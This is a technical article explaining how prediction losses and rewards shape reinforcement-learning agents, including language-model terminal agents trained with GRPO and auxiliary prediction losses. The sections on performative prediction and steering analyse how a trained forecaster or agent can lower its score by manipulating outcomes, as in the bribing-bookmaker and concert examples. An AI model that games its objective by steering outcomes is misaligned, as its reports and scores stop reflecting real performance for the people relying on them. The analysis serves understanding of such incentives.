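# Predictive Objectives and Reward in Reinforcement Learning

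## How losses and rewards train a network

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives numerical scores for what happens, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Most other neural network training is based on prediction. The network guesses a label, the next word of a text or the next frame of a video, and training reduces its error. Many current systems are trained both ways. For example, a language model that operates a computer first learns to predict text and later receives scores for completing tasks. Researchers have also added prediction to the reinforcement learning stage, sometimes as another error to reduce and sometimes as another score to increase.

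The same number can be used as a loss or a reward, but the effects on behaviour can differ. An agent can predict better because it has learned more about its surroundings, or because it has moved somewhere easier to predict. Whether training encourages the move depends on how the number changes the network's weights.

### Losses

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them. It turns an input into an output through layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple nonlinear function. A loss is a number computed from that output, usually a measure of error, and training adjusts the weights to lower it. The gradient is the list of the loss's derivatives with respect to each weight. Each derivative gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases, so training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss,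 then repeats with fresh data. Backpropagation, an application of the chain rule, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the layers.

Two losses cover most cases. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) derives both from the aim of making the observed data as probable as possible under the model. For categories such as words, this aim leads to cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of what occurred. The negative log-probability of a single observation is called its surprise. For quantities, the same aim leads to squared error, assuming the true values scatter around the prediction with a fixed Gaussian spread. In both cases, training needs a right answer to compare with the prediction, and every step from the weights to the loss must be differentiable.

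### Rewards and the policy gradient

A reward is a number that follows an action, and training uses it to make that action more or less likely. No formula has to connect the action to the reward. Roy points out that the person who sets the reward has to be able to rate a solution but need not know how to produce one.

The policy is the part of the system that chooses actions. It is written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. The return is the sum of the rewards over an attempt, though in some versions later rewards count for less. The value of a situation is the average return from there onwards under the current policy, and the advantage of an action is how far the average return after taking it exceeds that value. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* that when the only reward is 1 for success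 at the end and 0 for failure, value is the probability of success. An action's advantage is then the expected change it makes to that probability. In their example, an agent is told to clean a plate and put it in a cabinet. If putting the plate away dirty cuts the chance of success from, say, 0.6 to 0.2, that step has an advantage of −0.4, even though the reward comes only at the end of the attempt.

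Training should raise the average return, J. The network's weights affect J through the probabilities of the actions, but the rewards for those actions come from the environment, which usually can't be differentiated. For a single decision, the average reward is the sum of π(a) × r(a) over the possible actions, and its gradient is the sum of r(a) × ∇π(a). Since the derivative of a logarithm gives ∇π(a) = π(a) × ∇log π(a), the gradient equals the sum of π(a) × r(a) × ∇log π(a). This is the average of r(a) × ∇log π(a) over the policy's own actions, so the agent can estimate it by acting and recording the results.

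Longer attempts add little difficulty. The probability of a whole attempt is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms do not contain the weights, so they drop out, as OpenAI's *Part 3*, the policy-optimization chapter of its Spinning Up course, shows step by step. One may also subtract from the return any baseline that depends only on the situation. This leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and the derivative of 1 is zero, and a good baseline makes the estimate less noisy. With the value as baseline, the policy gradient is

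∇J = mean of [ advantage × ∇log π(a | s) ]

where the mean runs over sampled attempts, with the terms for the steps of each attempt added together. Every sampled action becomes more probable in proportion to how much better than expected it turned out, or less probable if it turned out worse. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, trace the main policy-gradient methods for language models back to this same J.

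Programmers implement the update by giving their software the quantity −advantage × log π(a | s), which they call a loss. OpenAI warns that this is not a loss in the usual sense, because its data must come from the current policy and its value does not measure performance. It can fall without limit on a given batch while the policy gets worse. The advantage enters as a fixed multiplier and no derivative passes through it, which matters for the comparison with a true loss.

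Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the standard method, estimates the value with a second network, the critic, which is trained to predict the return with a squared-error loss. Even ordinary reward training therefore contains a predictor. Critics can be inaccurate. In a text simulation of household tasks, Gao and colleagues took 195 pairs of actions with different estimated chances of success, and their critic ranked 57% of the pairs correctly, including 11 of the 12 clear cases.

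Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for language models, does not use a critic. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, 64 per question in that paper. The advantage of each attempt is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token (word or word fragment) in the attempt gets that advantage. A clipping rule limits how much one update can improve the training objective by changing a token's probability, and a penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy.

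Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1 each. The average reward is 0.25, so before the division the difference is +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the group contributes nothing to the policy gradient. A bonus that every attempt earns equally also cancels out, because only differences within the group matter.

GRPO improves on PPO largely by requiring less tuning and computation. In the mathematics comparison in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, PPO came close to GRPO only after careful tuning, and it needed a critic about as large as the policy. GRPO remains a common starting point. For example, *Range-GRPO* (2026) builds on a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation.

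### One number by two routes

A prediction error can enter training as a loss or as a reward. The two differ when the network samples an action, because ordinary backpropagation takes the derivative of a random draw to be zero. In *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015), the draw blocks the path from the weights that influence it to any later cost. The influence of those weights then has to enter through a separate term, the gradient of the draw's log-probability times the later costs, which is the policy gradient with costs in place of rewards. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) also describes the pathwise derivative, which applies when the draw can be rewritten as a smooth function of the weights and some independent noise. If everything after the draw is also differentiable, the gradient of a loss can pass back through the action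 directly.

In a small example of the ordinary case, an agent enters one of two rooms. It always sees the same wall in room A and the result of a fair coin flip in room B. The observation is coded as 1 for the wall or heads and 0 for tails. The policy has a single weight, the choice logit z, which sets the probability of A to 1/(1 + e^−z), so at z = 0 the agent enters each room half the time. A separate predictor keeps one guess per room and is scored by squared error.

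The error can first be used as a loss on the predictor. Each visit to A moves the guess for that room closer to 1, and the error there shrinks towards zero. In B, a guess g has an expected error of 0.25 + (g − 0.5)², so the best guess is 0.5, which gives an error of 0.25 on average. The predictor learns to predict both rooms as well as possible. The choice logit z does not appear in the predictor's calculation, so z receives no gradient and the agent keeps choosing at random. The agent's average error settles at 0.125, though it would fall to zero if the agent always entered A.

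Now let the policy also receive minus the error as a reward. Once the predictor has learned, A pays 0 and B pays −0.25. The value of standing at the doors is −0.125, so choosing A has an advantage of +0.125 and choosing B one of −0.125. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to z is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The product is 0.0625 in both cases, and so is the mean:

0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

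that is, the gap in reward times the two probabilities. The gradient is positive, z rises, and A becomes more likely. As the probability of A nears 1 the gradient gets smaller, but it keeps its sign, and the agent ends up in the room with the wall almost every time. With plus the error as reward, the calculation gives the same size with the opposite sign. The agent then drifts towards the coin, which no amount of learning will let it predict.

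The pull toward one room develops only as the predictor learns to predict the wall. If both guesses start at 0.5, the error is 0.25 in both rooms, so the advantages are zero and z doesn't change.

Some working systems have used prediction error as both a loss and a reward. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), a predictor is trained to reduce its error, while the policy receives that same error as an intrinsic reward, meaning a reward computed from the system's own state rather than from success at a task. The policy therefore learns to take actions that produce prediction error. *Fast Concept Mapping* (2021) applied this design to an agent in a simulated tower and noted that staying in one room would make the error very small and so earn little reward. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) tested a single prediction signal as a loss and as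 a reward for language-model agents and got very different results.

### When predictor and policy share weights

The example kept the predictor separate from the policy, as some systems do. *Using State Predictions for Value Regularization in Curiosity Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) contrasts an earlier design, whose predictor is wholly separate from the policy network, with its own design, in which both use the same feature extractor. Weights that feed both outputs are called shared weights. Nearly all of a language model's weights are shared, because the same network gives the next-token probabilities for both commands and the computer's replies. In *ECHO*, Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) train such a model with a GRPO term on its command tokens plus λ times a cross-entropy loss on the terminal's output tokens. The cross-entropy loss is an auxiliary loss, which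 is an extra loss added to the main objective, and λ sets its weight in the sum.

With shared weights, a loss can change an agent's actions without crediting them for their results. Suppose the two-room agent uses a single weight w, starting at 0, for both its guess and its choice. Its guess for room A is w, and its logit for choosing A is c × w for some fixed c. Training the guess moves w from 0 to 1. If c is 1, the probability of entering A rises from 0.5 to 0.73; if c is −1, it falls to 0.27. The direction of the change depends on the sign of c, an arbitrary feature of the network's wiring. Training never compares the two rooms, so the direction doesn't depend on which room is easier to predict.

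Such side effects can help or harm. Researchers add most auxiliary losses in the hope that features useful for prediction are also useful for action. In *Phasic Policy Gradient*, Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) tested this with the critic's loss as the auxiliary loss. On a benchmark of 16 video games, they found that sharing features between the policy and the critic was critical to performance, though the two objectives also interfered with each other. Their method alternates between training the policy and critic as separate networks and an auxiliary phase, which trains the policy network on the critic's task while a cloning term penalizes any change in the action probabilities. A version that uses fewer computing resources keeps one network and, while the policy trains, stops the critic's gradient from reaching the shared layers. It performed almost as well. Running the auxiliary phase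 too often still hurt performance, and Cobbe and colleagues suspect that each such phase disturbs the policy a little despite the penalty.

In a language model with an auxiliary loss, results depend heavily on λ. Shrivastava and colleagues found that values between 0.01 and 0.05 worked well, but at 0.2 some runs collapsed into commands whose output was easy to predict and no longer useful. The prediction term was a loss, so predictable output earned no reward, even though the behaviour resembles that of the agent that settled in front of the wall. Shrivastava and colleagues describe the two objectives as competing. One possible mechanism does not require actions to receive any credit. Where output is easy to predict, the prediction loss has almost no gradient, so a policy that drifts there under that loss gets little further push to leave. A drift towards predictable output is therefore,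 on its own, weak evidence that training rewarded the agent for it.

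## What separates predicting an outcome from pursuing it

In the two-room example, the predictor reduced prediction error by changing its guesses, while the policy reduced it by changing which room the agent entered. Philosophers make a similar distinction between belief and desire, and research on forecasts that affect events formalizes the distinction mathematically.

### Direction of fit

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Anscombe described a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If all goes well, the two lists are identical, but they differ in what counts as a mistake. In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, Searle supposes that both lists include bacon but the man bought pork chops. The detective can correct his list by replacing "bacon" with "pork chops". The shopper can't fix his mistake by changing his list, because the mistake is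 in what he bought.

Searle calls this a difference in direction of fit. The detective has to make his list match the world, while the shopper has to make the world match his list. Statements and descriptions work like the detective's list, while commands and promises work like the shopper's.

The same distinction applies to states of mind, since we correct a false belief by changing the belief but satisfy a desire by changing the world. Someone who believes a shop is open normally stops believing it when they find the door locked. Someone who wants the shop to be open can keep wanting it and ring the bell.

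Forecasts are harder to sort because the outcome hasn't happened yet. "I'm going to be late" could be an estimate based on the traffic or the announcement of a decision. If the speaker then arrives on time, the statement doesn't match the outcome in either case, so the mismatch doesn't show which it was. Anscombe used "prediction" broadly enough to cover orders and expressions of intention as well as estimates. She told intentions from estimates by how a speaker would justify them, with a reason to act for an intention and evidence for an estimate. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore makes the question "Why?", understood as a request for a reason to act, the mark of an intention as opposed to a mere prediction.

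Some philosophers see predicting an outcome and pursuing it as more closely related. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes an early view of David Velleman's, on which an intention is a self-fulfilling expectation. A person expects to go for a walk, wants to understand what he is doing, and therefore walks. Paul Grice had earlier complained that if deciding meant forming a belief without enough prior evidence, it would be "licensed wishful thinking". Michael Bratman objected to Velleman's view that someone who expects to trip over a step would also be motivated to trip. His objection applies to machines too, because a system that gains whenever its predictions come true also gains from fulfilling the unwelcome ones.

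### Forecasts that change events

A performative prediction is one whose announcement or use changes the probability of what it predicts. For example, a bank that rates a customer as risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make its predicted outcome less likely, as when a forecast of light traffic draws enough drivers onto the road to congest it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) traces the field's name to the philosophy of language, where an utterance is called performative if saying it performs an act, as saying "I apologize" makes an apology.

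Standard training theory assumes that the data come from a fixed probability distribution. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) replaces this with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with weights θ. The map is causal because it describes what would happen if someone set the weights to θ. A correlation between weights and data is not enough to establish this, just as the fact that a falling barometer often precedes rain does not mean that pushing the needle down would cause rain.

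Let Risk(θ, D(φ)) be the average loss of model θ on the data that result from deploying model φ. Three definitions follow:

- The performative risk of θ is Risk(θ, D(θ)), its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces.
- A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that this model produces. Refitting it to those data leaves it unchanged.
- A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, with each model judged on the data that it produces itself.

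Suppose a newspaper publishes a probability θ that a concert will sell out, and a higher figure attracts more buyers. The true probability is 0.3 + 0.5θ. The outcome y is 1 if the concert sells out and 0 if not, and the loss is (y − θ)². For any true probability p, the expected loss is p(1 − θ)² + (1 − p)θ², which simplifies to p − 2pθ + θ². Putting in p = 0.3 + 0.5θ cancels the squared terms and leaves

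expected loss = 0.30 − 0.10θ

One way to forecast is to publish a forecast, see how often such concerts sell out, and publish that frequency next time. If the first forecast is 0, the next ones are 0.3, 0.45, 0.525 and so on, with the distance to 0.6 halving each time. When the forecast is 0.6, the concerts sell out 60% of the time, so the forecast is accurate and refitting no longer changes it. This stable point is also a self-consistent prediction, meaning one that is still accurate after its own effect is counted. Its expected loss is 0.24.

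Minimising 0.30 − 0.10θ directly gives a different answer, θ = 1. The true probability p is then 0.8, so the forecast is 20 percentage points too high, but its expected loss is 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the accurate forecast of 0.6. The expected loss equals p(1 − p) + (θ − p)², where the first term measures how uncertain the outcome is and the second how inaccurate the forecast is. Raising the forecast from 0.6 to 1 reduces the first term from 0.24 to 0.16 and increases the second from 0 to only 0.04.

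The example is extreme because the loss is a straight line in θ, so its lowest point is at one end. When the forecast has a weaker effect, the exaggeration is milder. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin's probability of heads depends on the forecast and on a visible feature, which is either +1 or −1. The forecast is 0.5 plus θ times the feature. The true probability is 0.5 plus (μ + εθ) times the feature, where ε measures the forecast's influence. The stable θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ is 0.1, ε is 0.2 and the feature is +1, the stable forecast is 62.5%, which matches the true probability. The optimal forecast is 66.7%, but the true probability under it is 63.3%.

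In the 1950s, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, concluded that a public forecast can come true even when it affects the outcome. If the outcome lies between 0 and 1 and responds continuously to the forecast, at least one forecast equals the outcome it causes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount this work in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*.

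Refitting does not always find a self-consistent forecast. Suppose the probability of congestion is 1 minus the published forecast. A forecast of 0.2 leads to congestion 80% of the time, so the next forecast is 0.8, which leads to congestion 20% of the time. Refitting keeps alternating between the two and never reaches the self-consistent forecast of 0.5. Perdomo and colleagues proved that refitting converges if the loss is smooth and sufficiently curved and the data respond weakly enough to the model. For squared loss on a single forecast, the response is weak enough if the true probability changes by less than the forecast does. The concert example meets this condition, but the congestion example just misses it because the two changes are equal in size.

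A stable point is also easier to recognise than an optimal one. Checking stability takes only the data collected after deployment, whereas optimality depends on what would have happened under every other model. While the newspaper publishes 0.6, its records look the same as those of a concert series with a fixed 60% chance of selling out, so the newspaper can't tell from them that publishing 1 would lower the loss. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

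Real distribution maps are hard to measure. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records one by deploying many models in the real world. Most experiments in the field add an invented response to an existing dataset. The mathematics shows that a predictor can benefit from steering outcomes, but there is little evidence of how often this happens in practice or how large the benefit is.

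### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide the performative risk of a new model θ, which replaces a current model φ, into two parts:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Lowering the first part means predicting better under current conditions, which is called learning. The part in brackets is the effect of moving the data to new conditions, which is called steering. If the newspaper raises its forecast from 0.6 to 1, its expected loss under the old conditions rises from 0.24 to 0.40. The change in conditions then lowers the loss by 0.20, to 0.20. The newspaper ends with a smaller loss than the original 0.24, even though its new forecast is less accurate under the old conditions.

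The gradient divides in the same way, as Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, show. The learning term is the derivative of the loss with the data held fixed. The steering term is the derivative that comes only from the change in the data. For the concert forecast they are

learning term = 2(θ − p) = θ − 0.6

steering term = 0.5 × (1 − 2θ) = 0.5 − θ

and they add up to −0.1 everywhere. At the stable point, the learning term is 0 and the steering term is −0.1. A forecast of 0.6 has a loss of 0.16 if the concert sells out and 0.36 if it doesn't, so a sell-out is better for the score by 0.20. Raising the forecast raises the probability of a sell-out at half that rate, which gives −0.1. Training lowers the loss by moving against the gradient, so the steering term pushes the forecast up. At θ = 0.2 it would push the forecast down, since an empty seat would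 then suit the score better. The steering term favours whichever outcome the forecast already leans towards.

Ordinary training uses only the learning term. It treats recorded outcomes as fixed, so no derivative passes from them back to the forecasts that influenced them. Izzo and colleagues write the missing steering term as an average of the loss times the gradient of the log-probability of the data. This has the same form as the policy gradient, with a loss in place of a reward and an outcome in place of a sampled action. Their algorithm compares recent deployments to estimate how the data change with the model, then uses both terms to update the model. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) describes a newer method that deliberately perturbs the model to measure how the data change.

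Reward training needs no such addition. If the newspaper tried different forecasts and received minus the loss as a reward for each, forecasts near 1 would receive the highest average reward, and the policy gradient would make them more likely. The gradient would treat reward the same whether it came from fitting the outcome or from changing it. Perdomo and colleagues note that any performative prediction problem can be recast as reinforcement learning.

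### Two questions about influence

If a system is scored on its predictions, its incentive to change the world depends on whether its output can influence what it predicts and whether training credits it for that influence.

| | Training ignores any influence | Training credits any influence |
|---|---|---|
| **The output has no influence** | A rain forecast fitted to past records | A rain forecast rewarded for accuracy |
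| **The output has influence** | The concert forecast refitted to results, which settles at 0.6 | The concert forecast rewarded for accuracy, which moves to 1 |

Training systematically pushes towards steering only in the bottom right combination. In the top right, it would do so as soon as the output gained some influence. In the bottom left, the forecasts change events, but training does not favour a forecast for the change it makes.

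Influence here includes any effect on the outcomes that count towards the score, so the agent in the two-room example had influence because it could avoid the coin, even though it could not change it. Influence also comes in degrees. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure called performative power, the largest average change that a company can make to its users' data by changing its algorithm. A company with no performative power can only adapt to current conditions, much as a small seller has to accept the market price.

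Finding out whether a forecast influences the outcome usually requires varying the forecast. Suppose a newspaper randomly published either 0.4 or 0.8 as the probability that a concert would sell out. If concerts sold out 50% of the time after the first forecast and 70% after the second, the difference would reveal the forecast's influence. A newspaper that always publishes 0.6 can't detect this influence from its records.

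A weather forecaster shows why both questions matter. Her forecast does not affect whether it rains, so even if her pay depends on accuracy, she can't earn more by using it to influence the weather. If she could also choose which town to forecast for, she would have a reason to pick one in the desert, where it almost never rains, even though her choice would not change the weather anywhere.

Suppose a bookmaker earns more the lower the squared loss of the probability implied by his odds. If two teams are evenly matched, his expected loss is at least 0.25. If he bribes a player to raise the other side's chance of winning to 95% and sets his odds to match, his expected loss falls to 0.0475. He earns the same for a given reduction in loss whether he studies the teams or buys the result. Whether the bribe is profitable depends on its price and the risk of getting caught. A statistician who only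 refits the odds to past results would also learn to predict the fixed matches, but the refitting would not encourage more bribes.

A thermostat fits the scheme less neatly. It compares the room with a set temperature and turns on the heating when the room is too cold, so the setting has the same direction of fit as a shopping list, and the device influences the temperature. But it regulates the room by a rule that an engineer wrote, without any training, so the question about credit has no answer. If a learning thermostat were rewarded for keeping the gap between room and setting small, it would earn credit for heating the room, and also for moving the setting to match the room if it could do that.

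### Objective, training procedure and trained system

The thermostat example shows that what is true of a system's training may not be true of the trained system. The objective is distinct from both, so a claim about one of the three may not hold for the others.

An objective is the quantity to minimise or maximise. "Squared loss" does not fully specify one, because the loss could be averaged over past records or over the outcomes that each forecast would cause. For example, if forecasting a concert's probability of selling out as 1 would cause it to sell out, then 1 is the best forecast under the second average, while the best under the first is the past frequency of sell-outs.

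The training procedure determines which changes the system receives credit for. Suppose the newspaper's editors judge their forecaster every month by its loss on real concerts, which includes the effects of its forecasts, but update it only by refitting. It would then settle at 0.6, even though the editors' measure is lowest at 1. Selection can reverse this. If the editors refit many forecasters in separate towns and keep those with the lowest losses, a forecaster that happens to publish 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.23 and tends to beat one that publishes 0.6. The choice of which forecasters to keep then credits the exaggeration, even though no single update did. Determining what receives credit therefore requires looking at the whole procedure, including what developers decide to keep.

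Whether training gives a system credit for its influence does not determine what the trained system will do or why. A bookmaker with a strong financial reason to bribe may never think of it. A model fitted only to records of how bookmakers behave might learn to bribe because they did. Even a forecaster that publishes 1 for the concert might do so out of fixed habit, or because it has worked out which forecast will lead to the lowest loss.

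A change in how the audience responds could distinguish these possibilities. Let the true probability become 0.2 + 0.5θ, and give the forecaster this fact without training it further. A forecaster with a fixed habit would still publish 1, now with an expected loss of 0.30. One that seeks an accurate figure would publish 0.4, with an expected loss of 0.24. One that uses its influence to lower its loss would publish 0, which makes the true probability 0.2 and the expected loss 0.20. This last forecaster helped to fill the hall before, but would now help to keep it from selling out, because it pursues a predictable result.

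## Predictive losses added beside the reward

The concert forecaster had a single output, its forecast. Many agents have two, because they choose actions and also predict what will follow. The most common way to train both is to add an auxiliary loss to the policy's own loss:

total loss = policy loss + λ × prediction loss

The gradient of the policy loss gives the policy-gradient update. The prediction loss is usually the cross-entropy or squared error on the agent's next observation. Developers mostly choose the weight λ by trying several values, although some newer methods derive both losses from one objective.

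The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so each term of the objective trains only the weights that affect it. The reward term trains the weights that produce the action probabilities, the prediction error trains those that produce the predictions, and both train the shared layers, where λ sets the relative strength of the two gradients.

The agent's actions affect its prediction error, since they determine what it observes. For a single decision, let ℓ(a) be the prediction error after action a. The average error is the sum of π(a) × ℓ(a), and its gradient has two parts:

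sum of π(a) × ∇ℓ(a) + sum of ℓ(a) × ∇π(a)

The first part is the learning term and the second is the steering term. An auxiliary loss uses only the learning term, so it ignores the influence of the agent's output and never makes an action more likely because its result was easy to predict.

### Two early tests on video games

*Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) introduced UNREAL, an agent that learns games from the screen. UNREAL adds auxiliary losses to A3C, a policy-gradient method with a critic. The losses come from three tasks that share layers with the policy. In reward prediction, the network takes three recent frames and predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Value replay gives the critic extra training on stored experience. In pixel control, the network learns to estimate how much the agent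 could change each part of the screen.

Rewards are rare in many games, so Jaderberg and colleagues trained the reward predictor on equal numbers of rewarding and unrewarding moments. This sampling would distort a critic's estimates, but the agent uses the reward predictor only to shape the features that its shared layers compute from the screen.

On 13 levels of a three-dimensional maze game, UNREAL's average score was 87% of a human expert's, compared with 54% for A3C alone. UNREAL reached A3C's best performance in about a tenth of the steps. Jaderberg and colleagues also compared kinds of auxiliary task on three maze levels. Learning to control pixel changes worked better than predicting them, which worked better than reconstructing the current image. Reconstruction sped up early learning but led to lower final scores than A3C's. The researchers suspect that it used too much of the network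 for irrelevant scenery, since rewarding objects rarely appear on screen.

In *Loss is its own Reward*, Shelhamer, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2016) began by asking how much of an agent's training goes into learning features. They destroyed the weights that produce a trained agent's action probabilities and value estimates, and kept the rest. Retraining the agent was far faster than the original training, which suggests that most of the original training time had gone into learning features.

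They then trained features before any reinforcement learning, using 100,000 steps of random play on each of six Atari games. The three tasks were to predict the reward, to find a frame from the wrong moment in a short sequence, and to infer which actions the agent had taken between frames (inverse dynamics). A network pretrained on all three tasks together finished with 99% to 111% of the ordinary agent's score, depending on the game. Pretraining on a single task was less reliable. In Breakout, the wrong-frame task alone cut the final score to 37% of the ordinary agent's.

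In Pong, Shelhamer and colleagues found that adding the losses during reinforcement learning worked better than pre-training. Inverse dynamics failed as pre-training but helped when the agent learned it while learning to play. The researchers attribute the difference to the data. Random play shows only the situations that a random player reaches, while joint training keeps supplying examples from the situations the current policy reaches.

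### A pseudo-reward that never chooses an action

Pixel control is harder to classify than the other tasks because it has its own reward. Jaderberg and colleagues divide the central part of the screen into 400 small cells. The pseudo-reward for a cell is the average change in its pixels since the previous frame. For each cell and action, the network estimates the total change that would follow if the agent took that action and then acted to change the cell as much as possible. Later changes count for less in this total.

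The network learns these estimates by Q-learning. The target for each estimate is the change the agent observed over the next few steps plus the network's highest estimate from the situation the agent then reached, and the loss is the squared difference between estimate and target. Because the target is based on the best continuation rather than the one the agent chose, the network can use stored experience to learn about ways of playing that the agent never follows.

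Each cell's estimates imply a policy of taking the action with the highest estimate, and Q-learning credits actions for changing pixels within those policies. But UNREAL never acts on them. The policy that plays the game receives credit only for the game's rewards, so for that policy pixel control is an auxiliary loss. If the agent chose actions using the pixel-control estimates, the same training would drive it towards flickering walls.

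The added loss can still affect behaviour indirectly, through the layers it shares with the policy. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey, suggests that too large a weight on pixel control could lead an agent to seek highly random states, because the loss would bias the features towards whatever changes the pixels most. The survey offers this as a conjecture, without an experiment to test it. Jaderberg and colleagues did keep the weight small, between 0.01 and 0.1 in the maze game and between 0.0001 and 0.01 on Atari, where games differ greatly in how much their pixels change.

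### Why prediction helps

One reason to add a prediction loss is that it supplies a gradient when the reward doesn't. Suppose an agent solves a task in 3% of its attempts and GRPO compares 16 attempts at a time. The chance that all 16 fail is 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%, and such a group adds nothing to the policy gradient. Those attempts still contain thousands of words about what each action did, and a prediction loss gets a gradient from all of them.

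Prediction can also prevent representational collapse, in which a network computes nearly the same features for different situations and so can't respond to them differently. Fang and Stachenfeld (2023), in *Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain*, studied this with an agent that had to find a hidden reward on an 8-by-8 grid. An encoder turned a picture of the grid into a short list of features. One part of the network used these features to estimate the value of each action, and another used them to predict the next features. The prediction loss included a term that pushed apart the features of randomly chosen situations, because otherwise the network could predict perfectly by giving every situation the same features.

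The agent learned the task with or without the auxiliary loss when it had enough features, though prediction sped up learning. Prediction also let it learn the task with few features, while the other versions struggled. Merely adding a loss term didn't provide this benefit, so it seems to have come from learning how situations follow one another. More of the features stayed permanently at zero without either auxiliary term.

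In these tests the agent acted at random during training and used its learned policy only for evaluation. It therefore could not seek out predictable places while it learned, and the improvement must have come from better features.

The benefit vanished as Fang and Stachenfeld made the results of actions more random. Prediction also hurt transfer in one test, in which they froze the encoder after training, kept the reward in the same place and scrambled which squares led to which. Agents trained with prediction learned the new layout less well than agents trained only to keep situations apart, because the predictive agents' features reflected connections that no longer existed. Auxiliary prediction thus relies on actions having regular consequences that stay the same. This evidence comes from small networks and a very simple task, but researchers have since tested the same idea on a much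 larger scale with language-model agents.

### ECHO: predicting the terminal

A terminal agent types commands into a computer and reads the text that comes back, such as file listings and error messages. Standard GRPO uses this text only as input for the next command. ECHO, which Shrivastava and colleagues at Microsoft Research published in May 2026, adds a loss for predicting the text.

ECHO's prediction loss adds little computation, because calculating the GRPO term already requires running the network over the whole transcript, which gives a next-token probability at every position. ECHO sums the negative log-probabilities of the tokens in the terminal output, divides by the output's length, and multiplies by λ. Shrivastava and colleagues exclude the standard warnings that follow a malformed command, because the model memorised them within about 60 training steps.

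They trained on 8,770 terminal tasks, with 16 attempts per task and a reward of 1 if the final state passed the task's tests. The starting models were Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, and a version of Qwen3-8B already trained on about 15,000 expert demonstrations. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that succeeded after training, on 100 held-out tasks of the same kind and on TerminalBench-2.0, a harder public benchmark.

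| Starting model | Held-out tasks: GRPO | Held-out tasks: ECHO | TerminalBench-2.0: GRPO | TerminalBench-2.0: ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9 | 63.7 | 2.70 | 5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B with expert demonstrations | 63.5 | 73.1 | 7.64 | 7.87 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.3 | 65.0 | 5.17 | 10.79 |

Each model attempted the 89 tasks in TerminalBench-2.0 five times, for a total of 445 attempts. The 8B model's successes rose from 12 to 23, and the 14B model's from 23 to 48. Shrivastava and colleagues put the standard error of each percentage at about 1.5 points, which implies about 2.1 points for the difference between two independent runs. The 14B model's gain of 5.6 points is well above that, but the 8B model's gain of 2.5 points is only slightly above it, and the model with expert demonstrations gained only one success. The evidence for the 8B models is stronger on the held-out tasks, where they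 improved by about 9 points.

The base 8B model with ECHO also matched the expert-trained model with GRPO on the held-out tasks, and closed half of the gap between them on TerminalBench-2.0. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that much of what demonstrations teach is how terminals respond, and that a model can learn this from its own commands but has more difficulty learning strategy that way.

To test whether ECHO had taught the models about terminals, the researchers measured the models' surprise on transcripts from a different, larger model. For Qwen3-14B, the average surprise per token of output fell from 0.24 to 0.07 on the held-out tasks, and by less on unfamiliar ones. Training with GRPO alone barely changed it. Because the models under test had not chosen the commands in these transcripts, the drop must come from learning to predict terminal output rather than from choosing commands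 with predictable output.

Shrivastava and colleagues tried seven values of λ and found that 0.01 to 0.05 worked. Below that range, the policy gradient dominated, so the prediction error fluctuated or even rose. At 0.1, task success levelled off or fell, and the collapse described earlier occurred at 0.2. Within the range, a constant λ was enough, because the prediction error falls quickly as the model learns what terminals print, and the prediction gradient shrinks with it.

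### What to predict, and how strongly

Other groups published similar methods in 2026 and tested them mostly on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. *ENVRL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines prediction of the next observation with inverse dynamics, and reduces the weight on both to zero over the course of training. A model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded on 77.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 67.0% of WebShop tasks, compared with 72.8% and 56.8% under GRPO alone. Keeping the weights constant reduced the gain by 3 to 4 percentage points. Doubling the starting weight from 0.2 to 0.4 removed nearly all of the gain, and left the agent slightly worse than GRPO alone on ALFWorld.

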